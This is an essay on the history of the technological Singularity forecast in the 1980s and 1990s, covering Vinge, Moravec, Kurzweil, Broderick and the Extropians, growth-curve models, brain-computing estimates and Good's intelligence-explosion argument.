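# The Singularity as a dated forecast in the 1980s and 1990s, and how scientists received it

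## The people and publications behind the Singularity idea, 1983 to 2000

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in human history that would follow the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. A small group of computer scientists, science-fiction writers and futurists, mostly in the United States, developed the prediction in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the group knew one another, if only by email. Several dated the Singularity, usually to the first half of the twenty-first century. Some used the term for a time when technology would change extraordinarily fast, others for a time that nobody living beforehand could foresee, and many conflated the two.

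### From von Neumann to Vinge

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function is no longer well behaved, such as x = 0 for 1/x, whose value grows without limit as x approaches zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay for his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. That sentence follows a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day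 lose interest in science, and it does not mention thinking machines.

Vernor Vinge taught in the mathematical sciences department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he presented the idea in a short opinion column for *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction*, lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, as a novelist, that anyone who wanted to set a believable story more than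 a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to follow the plot.

Vinge made the case at length ten years later, at VISION-21, a symposium in March 1993 sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract of his paper, *The Singularity* (1993), opens with the forecast "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and predicts that the human era will end shortly after. A friend pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results in thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version he revised for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Ulam and von Neumann with the word but thought that von Neumann had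 meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and his account of what would follow drew on the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had predicted an "intelligence explosion."

Vinge let anyone copy the paper in full for noncommercial use, which suited the early web. By then the word "Singularity" was already spreading through science fiction. Marc Stiegler had explained it to readers of *Analog* in 1989, and by 1994 it was familiar enough to mock. That spring, a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* described the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers could no longer see the point of a career in microelectronics, which they found boring, or genetic engineering, which they considered obsolete.

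### The engineers and their backers

Vinge had a ready audience in people who already believed that technology could overcome most limits. The historian McCray (2012), in *California Dreamin’*, traces their outlook to a fierce debate in the 1970s about whether the world economy would have to stop growing. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, set off the debate in 1972 by publishing *The Limits to Growth*. Technological enthusiasts, many of them in California, rejected the idea that growth had to stop. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill planned cities in orbit in detail, and when they were not built, some of his followers turned to other frontiers. McCray calls the leaders of such movements "visioneers". They had technical training, did real engineering studies for a society that did not exist yet, and sought money and publicity for it, mostly outside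 the usual system of research grants.

As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Eric Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant and helped to organize the L5 Society, a club for would-be space settlers. Around 1980 his interest moved from space to molecules. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he argued that engineered proteins could be used to build molecular machines, which could then build better ones, until engineers could place matter atom by atom. His popular 1986 book on the subject, *Engines of Creation*, sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Reason's *Premature Prophets*. That year Drexler and his wife Christine Peterson, a chemical engineer also from MIT, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare for nanotechnology.

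Foresight's money came from the software business. John Walker of Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus were early donors. An organizer told McCray that a more typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public and gave a few thousand of it to Foresight. Peterson said nanotechnology appealed to programmers because they knew what they could do with bits and loved the thought of doing it with atoms. Drexler then received mainstream attention, including an invitation from Senator Al Gore to speak at a congressional hearing in 1992, but scientists and officials largely passed him over when they set up a national nanotechnology programme at the end of the decade. His work mattered to Singularity forecasters because it offered a way for a fast mind to turn its designs into objects quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence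 and nanotechnology would each fairly soon lead to the other.

Hans Moravec held a more conventional post, as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His book *Mind Children* (1988) supplied the estimate of the brain's computing power on which many of the dates came to rest. He was also the least sentimental of the group. When the critic Mark Dery asked him in 1993 what his robots would do to society, Moravec replied that the social and economic implications were "largely irrelevant", since the machines would leave people behind like the second stage of a rocket. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement's politics, treats the answer as an extreme case of its "libertarian transhumanism". (Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the species.)

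Ray Kurzweil eventually reached more readers than any of them. He was an inventor and businessman known for a machine that read print aloud to blind people. He set out his forecasts in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The Australian science-fiction writer and critic Damien Broderick wrote a whole book about the Singularity for general readers, *The Spike* (1997). The title was his name for the Singularity, and Broderick (2012) explained that it referred to a spike on the graph of human progress.

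McCray's term "visioneer" fits Drexler better than it fits the group as a whole. Vinge and Broderick designed nothing and raised no funds, but they described a common outcome for the engineers' separate projects.

### The Extropians

The people who discussed that ending most persistently called themselves Extropians. Their founder, Max More, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. In *New Enlightenment*, a talk published by Telepolis, he remembered thinking of the Britain of his youth as "some horrible jail". He left for California to take a doctorate in philosophy. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he met another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, at the University of Southern California, and the two started the magazine *Extropy*. They printed about fifty copies of the first issue in 1988. The title was meant as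 the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

An email list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute held its first conference in 1994 and three more by the end of the decade. It never had much money, and its headquarters were a room upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. The ten books recommended in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* give a fair idea of the group's opinions. They include *Engines of Creation*, *Mind Children*, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, David Friedman's case for a society without government, and the economist Julian Simon's argument that human ingenuity keeps resources from running out.

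The mailing list did more for the Singularity idea than the magazine or the institute. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent searchable edition, holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Its introductory page repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Drexler, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Some of them wrote far more than others. Early subscribers had agreed to keep their messages private, and the public archive begins only in 1996, so the group's formation is harder to reconstruct than its later debates.

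Three of the list's members became better known than the founders. Robin Hanson had worked on artificial intelligence at Lockheed and NASA before he took up economics, and in 1998 he was a health-policy fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. Nick Bostrom, a Swede, was writing a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a later profile in the New Yorker, describes the transhumanists he had joined as a "fractious quasi-utopian movement". Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught teenager from Chicago when he wrote *Staring Into the Singularity* in 1996. Anders Sandberg, another regular of the same circles, recommended the essay on his website as "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating". In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has since disowned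 everything he wrote through 2002 as "completely obsolete".

By 1998 some of these writers wanted academic standards as well as email discussion. The *Journal of Transhumanism* launched online that year, and its second volume included Hanson's economic analysis, *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?* In September Hanson organized a debate on Vinge's idea, which Vinge joined by email. Fifteen selected messages from the debate, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), are among the best records of what the group believed and where its members disagreed.

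### What the newspapers saw

Reporters were more interested in the Extropians than in their forecasts. Ed Regis profiled the group for *Wired* in 1994, and More told him that his new surname was a reminder "always to improve, never to be static". The following March the London *Observer* put the Extropians on the cover of its magazine. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" crowded into a Culver City flat, where the ceiling was too low for the leap towards the stars that was supposed to end the Extropian handshake. He met a man who called himself Jay Prime Positive and wanted several bodies, at least one of them female, and a software tester at Apple who also modelled lingerie. The group had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on its email list.

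McClellan's article was only partly scornful. He found More calm and rational enough that "you find yourself being drawn in", and he noted that scientists in respectable laboratories were discussing the same ideas. The *Ottawa Citizen* ran a shortened version a week later, *Up, up and away* (1995), so the two newspaper portraits are essentially the same article. Both versions told readers about frozen brains, privatized oceans and free love, but neither used the word Singularity or gave a date that anyone could check.

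The members had mixed feelings about the coverage. In a 1998 list message, Bryan Moss recalled that *Wired* had since called them the "dark side" in an article on wearable computers. Another member complained that a Boston paper had portrayed people like them as geeks with no sex lives. The handshake had been partly a joke from the start. In 2001, Morrow confirmed that Regis had described it correctly except for the position of the thumb and admitted that it was very silly, and More added that he still did it.

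### What the word meant

By the late 1990s the Singularity had several definitions. In 1993 Vinge called superhuman intelligence its essence. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said he used the name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Sandberg, who was studying computational neuroscience in Stockholm, acknowledged in *The Singularity*, on his Transhuman Page, that the term had no clear definition, and included a joke at the top calling it the "Techno-Rapture".

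Sandberg distinguished three uses of the term. In the *transcension*, people become something more than human, or give way to it, by improving their brains or copying their minds into computers, and what follows is fundamentally different from all earlier history. The more modest *inflexion point* is the moment when accelerating progress reaches its fastest rate and begins to slow down. The *prediction horizon* is the date after which present-day people can no longer say much about what is going on. Sandberg thought the transcension the most dangerous of the three because discussions of it tended to stop at the claim that nothing could be known about the world afterwards, much as a believer might stop at the will of God.

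Bostrom divided the Singularity idea into three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that its graph looks almost vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that minds much smarter than people will come into existence and cause the change. *Unpredictability* is the claim that no one can know beforehand what will come after it. Vinge appeared to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether a Singularity would have occurred if the first two claims came true and the third did not. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling, so that people would stop talking past each other. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because if nobody could foresee any consequences, nobody would have a reason to try to make things go well.

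Whether a Singularity forecast can be checked depends on how it defines the Singularity. If the Singularity is an inflexion point, people can recognize it only after growth has slowed. If it is a prediction horizon, it may recede as people approach it and learn more. The arrival of a mind more capable than any human is at least an event, and Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030.

People continued to use "singularity" in different senses after the 1990s. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in use, though he thought most of them clustered around the three ideas Bostrom had distinguished in 1998. The philosopher David Thorstad also notes the variety of meanings in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. For his own argument, he takes a singularity claim to be that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration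 will produce a discontinuity in human history. According to AISafety.info's guide to the terms, AI safety researchers have largely stopped using the word.

### The shapes of growth

Verticality and the inflexion point are both claims about a curve's shape, and most arguments over dates depend on distinguishing three shapes.

A quantity X that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. Its rate of change, X′, is proportional to its size: X′ = rX, where r is a constant. Money at compound interest grows this way. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, thought that scientific knowledge did too, doubling every ten to twenty years.

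In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. The simplest case is X′ = gX², where doubling the quantity quadruples its speed of growth. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second takes 10, the third 5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 40 years, at which point X becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. Such growth can have ordinary causes. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. World population roughly followed such a curve for a long time, then fell below it in the 1970s. Sandberg adds that hardly anyone has expected real progress to become infinite. A hyperbolic curve that fits the past is better read as a warning that something will have to change before the predicted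 date of the singularity.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling K, following X′ = r(K − X)X. Growth slows because the term in brackets shrinks as X nears K. It is fastest halfway to K, which is Sandberg's inflexion point.

All quantities in the table start at 1. The first three take 20 years to double for the first time, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10. The last column shows a faster exponential that doubles every two years.

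| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 | 32,768 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 40 | 3.5 | about 741,000 |
| 40 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 | about 1.05 million |
| 100 | 32 | – | 8.7 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

The first three columns are hard to tell apart for the first 30 years, and would be harder still with real, untidy data. In year 30, someone could defend any of the three forecasts for year 40, which are 4, infinity and 3.6.

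The last column is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. Futurists of the 1990s often used the name more loosely to mean the falling price of computing. The trend can outlast any one way of making computers. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, pictured hardware progress as a line along the top of the curves of individual technologies, with each taking over as the one before it levels off.

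Even at that pace, the growth is only exponential, and an exponential curve has no special point. The last column multiplies by 32 every decade, and any stretch of the curve looks like any other once the vertical scale is adjusted. Moore's law alone therefore gives no date for a Singularity. A forecaster who wants one has to decide which level of computing power matters, and Moravec and Kurzweil chose the human brain's.

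## The view that computing trends fix the date

Forecasting when computers will match the brain requires knowing how much computing a brain does, how much an affordable computer does now, and how quickly that amount doubles. Moravec (1998) estimated all three in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, published in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and concluded that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

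### A brain measured in MIPS

Moravec built robots that navigated by sight, so he knew how much computing various visual tasks took. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow a patch of grey well enough to guide a cruise missile, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicles had done on long trips. To extend this scale to a whole brain, he turned to the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job.

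A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, and does so about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes:

100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, a computer needs 100 million MIPS to match the brain.

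The method measures what nerve tissue achieves, regardless of how it does so. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a reader, Paul Hughes, objected that structures inside each neuron might do much extra computing. Moravec answered that the retina's performance already included whatever those structures contributed. His estimate was only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too little to simulate a real one. He was counting on very efficient programs that would do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without copying any of them.

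The estimate depends on whether the retina is typical of the brain. Moravec said he would have used some other part of the brain if he had known of programs to compare it with. He thought 100 million MIPS could be too high, because the retina has to be thin and transparent, so its computing may be packed unusually tightly. The figure could also be too low, because better designs may have evolved in the rest of the brain, where there were fewer constraints.

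One of his two checks compared memory with speed. Through most of computing history, machines had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which at that ratio matches 100 million MIPS exactly. But the byte per synapse was a guess, and brains need not have the same ratio as computers.

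The other check came from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess. He had no separate evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times more power to win, a third might have seemed plausible too, and if it had needed ten times less, so might a three-hundredth.

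### The price of computing

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec doubted that anyone would devote one to imitating a single person when the world had "millions of inexpensive original-model humans". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, so he asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS.

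He plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, using data from about 150 machines. It grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. After the war it doubled every two years, then every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line.

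The Yale economist Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, measured the same century and found that computing performance per dollar had improved between one trillion and five trillion times. His average growth rate after 1940, 55 percent a year, means a doubling about every 19 months. His results support Moravec on the size of the trend but less so on its shape, because Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before the Second World War and a large acceleration around the war. A single jump in the 1940s gives less reason than a steadily bending curve would to expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

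The forecast needed the trend to last another thirty years, and well-informed people in the chip industry repeatedly argued that it could not. Moravec replied that engineers had made similar predictions in the mid-1970s, when a chip held about ten thousand components and its finest details, at 3 micrometres, were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. They wrote that progress would soon end because stray atoms would ruin the parts, neighbouring wires would interfere with each other, and heat could not escape. Manufacturers then changed to shorter wavelengths, lower voltages and better insulators, and progress sped up. Moravec said the solutions had been in research laboratories for years, but engineers busy perfecting the existing process had hardly noticed them.

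By 1996 there were new warnings that chips would soon stop improving. A new factory cost close to a billion dollars, and chip details were nearing 0.1 micrometres, a size at which electrons would leak out of transistors by quantum tunnelling. Moravec thought the giant factories were a sign of fierce competition, since cheaper plants could make the same chips in smaller numbers at a somewhat higher price. Researchers were already testing components that used quantum effects and improved as they shrank. He thought existing methods would last another decade anyway, based on prototype chips inside the semiconductor companies.

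This is a good argument against trusting a list of obstacles, because the people who know most about the current technology's problems are often not the people developing the next one. It is a weaker argument that a replacement will always be ready, because the industry's past successes don't show how many more are physically possible.

### Why slow progress in AI did not count against the forecast

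Many AI researchers scoffed at Moravec's timetable. Computers had barely reached the mental level of an insect in half a century, and these researchers found an estimate of a few more centuries more believable. Moravec replied that for thirty of those years AI programs had run on computers with only insect-level computing power. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, he wrote that the field's budgets had shrunk as fast as computers improved. AI laboratories used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so each program still had about 1 MIPS. Prices could hardly go lower, and after 1990 the power available to each program began to double every year. Within a few years programs were reading text and recognizing speech, and robots were driving across the country.

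Chess was the exception, and it supported Moravec's argument. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so they gave chess programmers their best machines, and chess programs went from hopeless to world champion in forty years. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and, especially, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could explore.

Hanson asked Moravec whether, if computing power per researcher drove progress, it would make sense to fire nearly everyone and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a standard computer has 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with standard computers then succeed in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the others brings success forward to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a ten-million-dollar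 machine, brings it forward to year 14, provided that ten people can make all the necessary discoveries. Moravec did not think they could, since AI would take a lot of trial and error and some luck. But under existing conditions he considered computing power "the pacing factor".

He also saw no point in a crash programme, because under the model, spending a hundred times more on each computer would gain about six years at best. Falling prices would provide the same computing power without the extra spending.

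### The crossing date

Moravec's reasoning fits into one formula:

crossing date = start year + doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

AI programs had 1,000 MIPS available in 2000, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart on Carnegie Mellon's robotics website, and Moravec used the same figure in a talk at Stanford. The power needed, 100 million MIPS, is 100,000 times as much. Reaching it takes about 16.6 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 100,000. If each doubling takes 12 months, AI programs will have that much power in about 2017. At 18 months the date is 2025, and at 24 months it is 2033. Nordhaus's average of 19 months gives 2026.

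Forecasters were confident because the date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so a large error in the estimate moves the date only modestly. If matching the brain takes ten times more computing than Moravec thought, computers need 3.3 more doublings, or five years at 18 months each. In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg counted the signals passing between groups of about 100 neurons in the cortex and arrived at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. At the same doubling rate, that moves the date from 2025 to 2035.

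Sandberg also suggested scaling up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but it would mean the figure was too large and would make the date five to ten years earlier. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution could build two small neurons as easily as one large one.

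Specialists disagreed by much more than a factor of a hundred. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which the computer company Thinking Machines asked how to build a machine that thinks. Some participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the same computers ten orders of magnitude short. Applying the formula to both figures gives these dates:

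| Shortfall in 1992 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10 billion times | 33 | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

A ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain's computing power thus moves the date by between 23 and 46 years, depending on the doubling time. That spread is small given the size of the disagreement, and even the latest date falls within the twenty-first century. But the doubling time matters about as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power. If computers fall short of the brain by a factor of 10 billion, doubling every two years instead of every year delays the date by 33 years.

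The table covers the largest computers, and cheap ones reach the same power later. For a $1,000 machine to match a $10 million one, computing power per dollar must rise ten-thousandfold, which takes 13.3 doublings, or twenty years at 18 months each. *Mind Children* has the same gap. Hal Finney recalled on the Extropians' list in 1999 that Moravec had expected $10 million supercomputers to match the brain before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030.

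The formula assumes that the trend lasts until computers match the brain, but Vinge was not sure it would. He thought that if the brain was really ten orders of magnitude ahead, the Singularity might never happen, rather than just happen later. Chips would become too complicated for people to design without help from intelligent machines, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

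### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec attributed the long trend in computing to resourceful engineers. Ray Kurzweil wanted a general reason for the trend to continue, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he proposed the law of accelerating returns. He restated it at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil argued that evolution speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next, and he regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution. For example, engineers use the best existing computers to design new ones. He also argued that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate increase. He thought that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

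Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covered only the last part of the graph. Kurzweil counted four earlier "paradigms" of computing before integrated circuits: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each followed an S-curve, and the next paradigm took over as growth slowed. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips. Engineers who said Moore's law was ending could therefore be right without contradicting his forecast.

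He also turned the law into a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If V is proportional to W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, both grow exponentially. If total spending on computers also grows exponentially, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth, and fitted this curve to his data:

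calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve the doubling time is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 20 million billion calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure if one calculation counts as one instruction. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion human brains around 2049. He noted that much higher or lower estimates of the brain's computing power would move the dates by relatively few years.

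Kurzweil and Moravec both arrived at the 2020s, but their agreement is weaker support for the date than it may seem. Their estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200, but Kurzweil also assumed that calculations of the kind the brain performs would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones, which cancels most of the difference. The two also did not have separate evidence about prices, since *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, the notes to a version of Kurzweil's graph, includes Moravec's data among the sources.

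Kurzweil said that even double exponential growth never becomes infinite. He used "Singularity" for a stretch of the curve so steep that it would look vertical to the people of his day. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked whether the curve could reach infinity if computers themselves produced the new knowledge. In his model, if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, the result is an ordinary exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

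He found a neater version four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, took a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at the rate

x′ = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

and becomes infinite at time t = n. If the exponent is 2, infinity arrives at time 1. If it is 1.1, infinity arrives at time 10, and if it is 1.01, at time 100. At exactly 1 it never arrives. A date for infinity therefore depends on a difference in the exponent that real data could hardly reveal, whereas the date for matching the brain moves only a few years when the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. Sandberg did try to fit a hyperbolic curve to Moravec's price data, and reported that the growth was faster than exponential but apparently not hyperbolic.

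### Broderick's S-curves

Damien Broderick reported on other people's curves, and he was more openly suspicious of them than Moravec or Kurzweil were. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) recounts a talk that Vinge gave to computing professionals in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge granted that no exponential process goes on forever, but he expected the succession of technologies that he would describe again in 2005 to keep the computing trends going for another three decades.

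A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose that each new kind of computer levels off at 1,000 times the power of the one before, and that a new kind takes over every twenty years. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so over the long run power doubles every two years, although each technology eventually stops improving. If a replacement comes late, power stays flat until it arrives. If replacements come closer and closer together, growth is faster than exponential. Broderick later imagined this kind of future, a run of accelerating S-curves that ended in "opacity" for anyone trying to look ahead.

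He doubted whether anyone should trust the graphs. Extending a curve into the future was "nothing but guesswork and faith", he wrote, and an exponential was just the next thing to try after a straight line. He proposed rating the wishful thinking in a forecast on a "bogosity" scale from one to ten. He gave the flat Earth a ten and, provisionally, the rising curve towards superintelligence a five.

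Moore's law impressed him more, partly because of the hunt for large prime numbers. In 1997 someone estimated that searchers would find a prime with a million digits within a decade, and in June 1999 they found one with more than two million. This is not very good evidence about the price of computing, though, because the record came from an internet project that pooled volunteers' computers, so it also reflects how many people joined.

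Broderick cited Dan Clemmensen, a systems engineer who expected a superintelligence to emerge from the internet before May 2006. Clemmensen also argued that nobody should believe his forecast, because if technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change that brings about the Singularity will happen in the last year, and nobody can sensibly date it ten years ahead. Broderick found this argument persuasive, though he thought the 2006 date was preposterous.

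The argument does not work if computing power grows at a steady exponential rate. With annual doubling, half of the final computing power arrives in the last year, but someone who trusts the doubling time can still calculate which year that will be. Clemmensen's point is stronger if the doubling time is changing, or if the last step needs a discovery that computing trends can't predict. He thought the missing piece might be a single program that somebody would add to a network that was already powerful enough.

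### Forecasting as far as the edge

Vinge named a 25-year window for the Singularity's arrival, though he said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after it. These positions are consistent because until the Singularity, the inventors are people with familiar motives. Vinge thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that if one government banned the research, somebody else would get there first. Thousands of engineers in competing companies were working toward the same goal, so the trend did not depend on any one person or invention. After the Singularity, the inventors would be minds of a different kind, and a century of data about human engineers would be little help in predicting what they would do.

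People would also be able to watch the Singularity approach. Vinge expected automation to replace increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Moravec compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. It had covered the lowlands of arithmetic and record-keeping fifty years earlier and had now reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He thought it would cover the peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century. He expected robots to move and perceive as well as a lizard by 2010.

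In the 1980s, Kurzweil found it hard to imagine what would follow machines more intelligent than people. After thinking about it for twenty years, he believed that people could reason abstractly well enough to say something meaningful about it.

None of the three thought that computing power alone would make a machine think. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain in ever finer detail, with scanners that were also improving exponentially. Moravec expected robots to acquire their abilities in small, commercially useful steps, roughly as animals had. Vinge predicted many false starts with the software and thought that machines would probably not become self-aware until their hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. The date when hardware matches the brain is therefore closer to an earliest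 likely date for the Singularity than to a best guess. Yet Vinge's own forecast left almost no time for false starts. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, while most people at the 1992 workshop expected the hardware to match the brain between 2002 and 2032.

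## The view that smarter minds cause the break

A computing trend can show when a cheap machine will match a brain, but not why history would break at that date. A machine that merely equalled one person would add one more worker to a world of several billion. Writers who expected a break also needed to argue that computers could speed up their own improvement if they became better than people at designing computers.

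### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

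The idea was older than the paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) finds it in an article Good published in 1959. The timeline also includes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Good's definition sets the starting point very high, and he needed a way to reach it from a machine of ordinary ability. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. His explosion cannot start without this step, yet he gave no reason for the factor of two.

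Even if every machine designs a better one, an explosion also depends on how large the improvements are and how long each one takes, and Good estimated neither. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one 5 percent better still, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

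Most of his paper is about how brains store memories and meanings. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters in place of wires. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. It would also have to be good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

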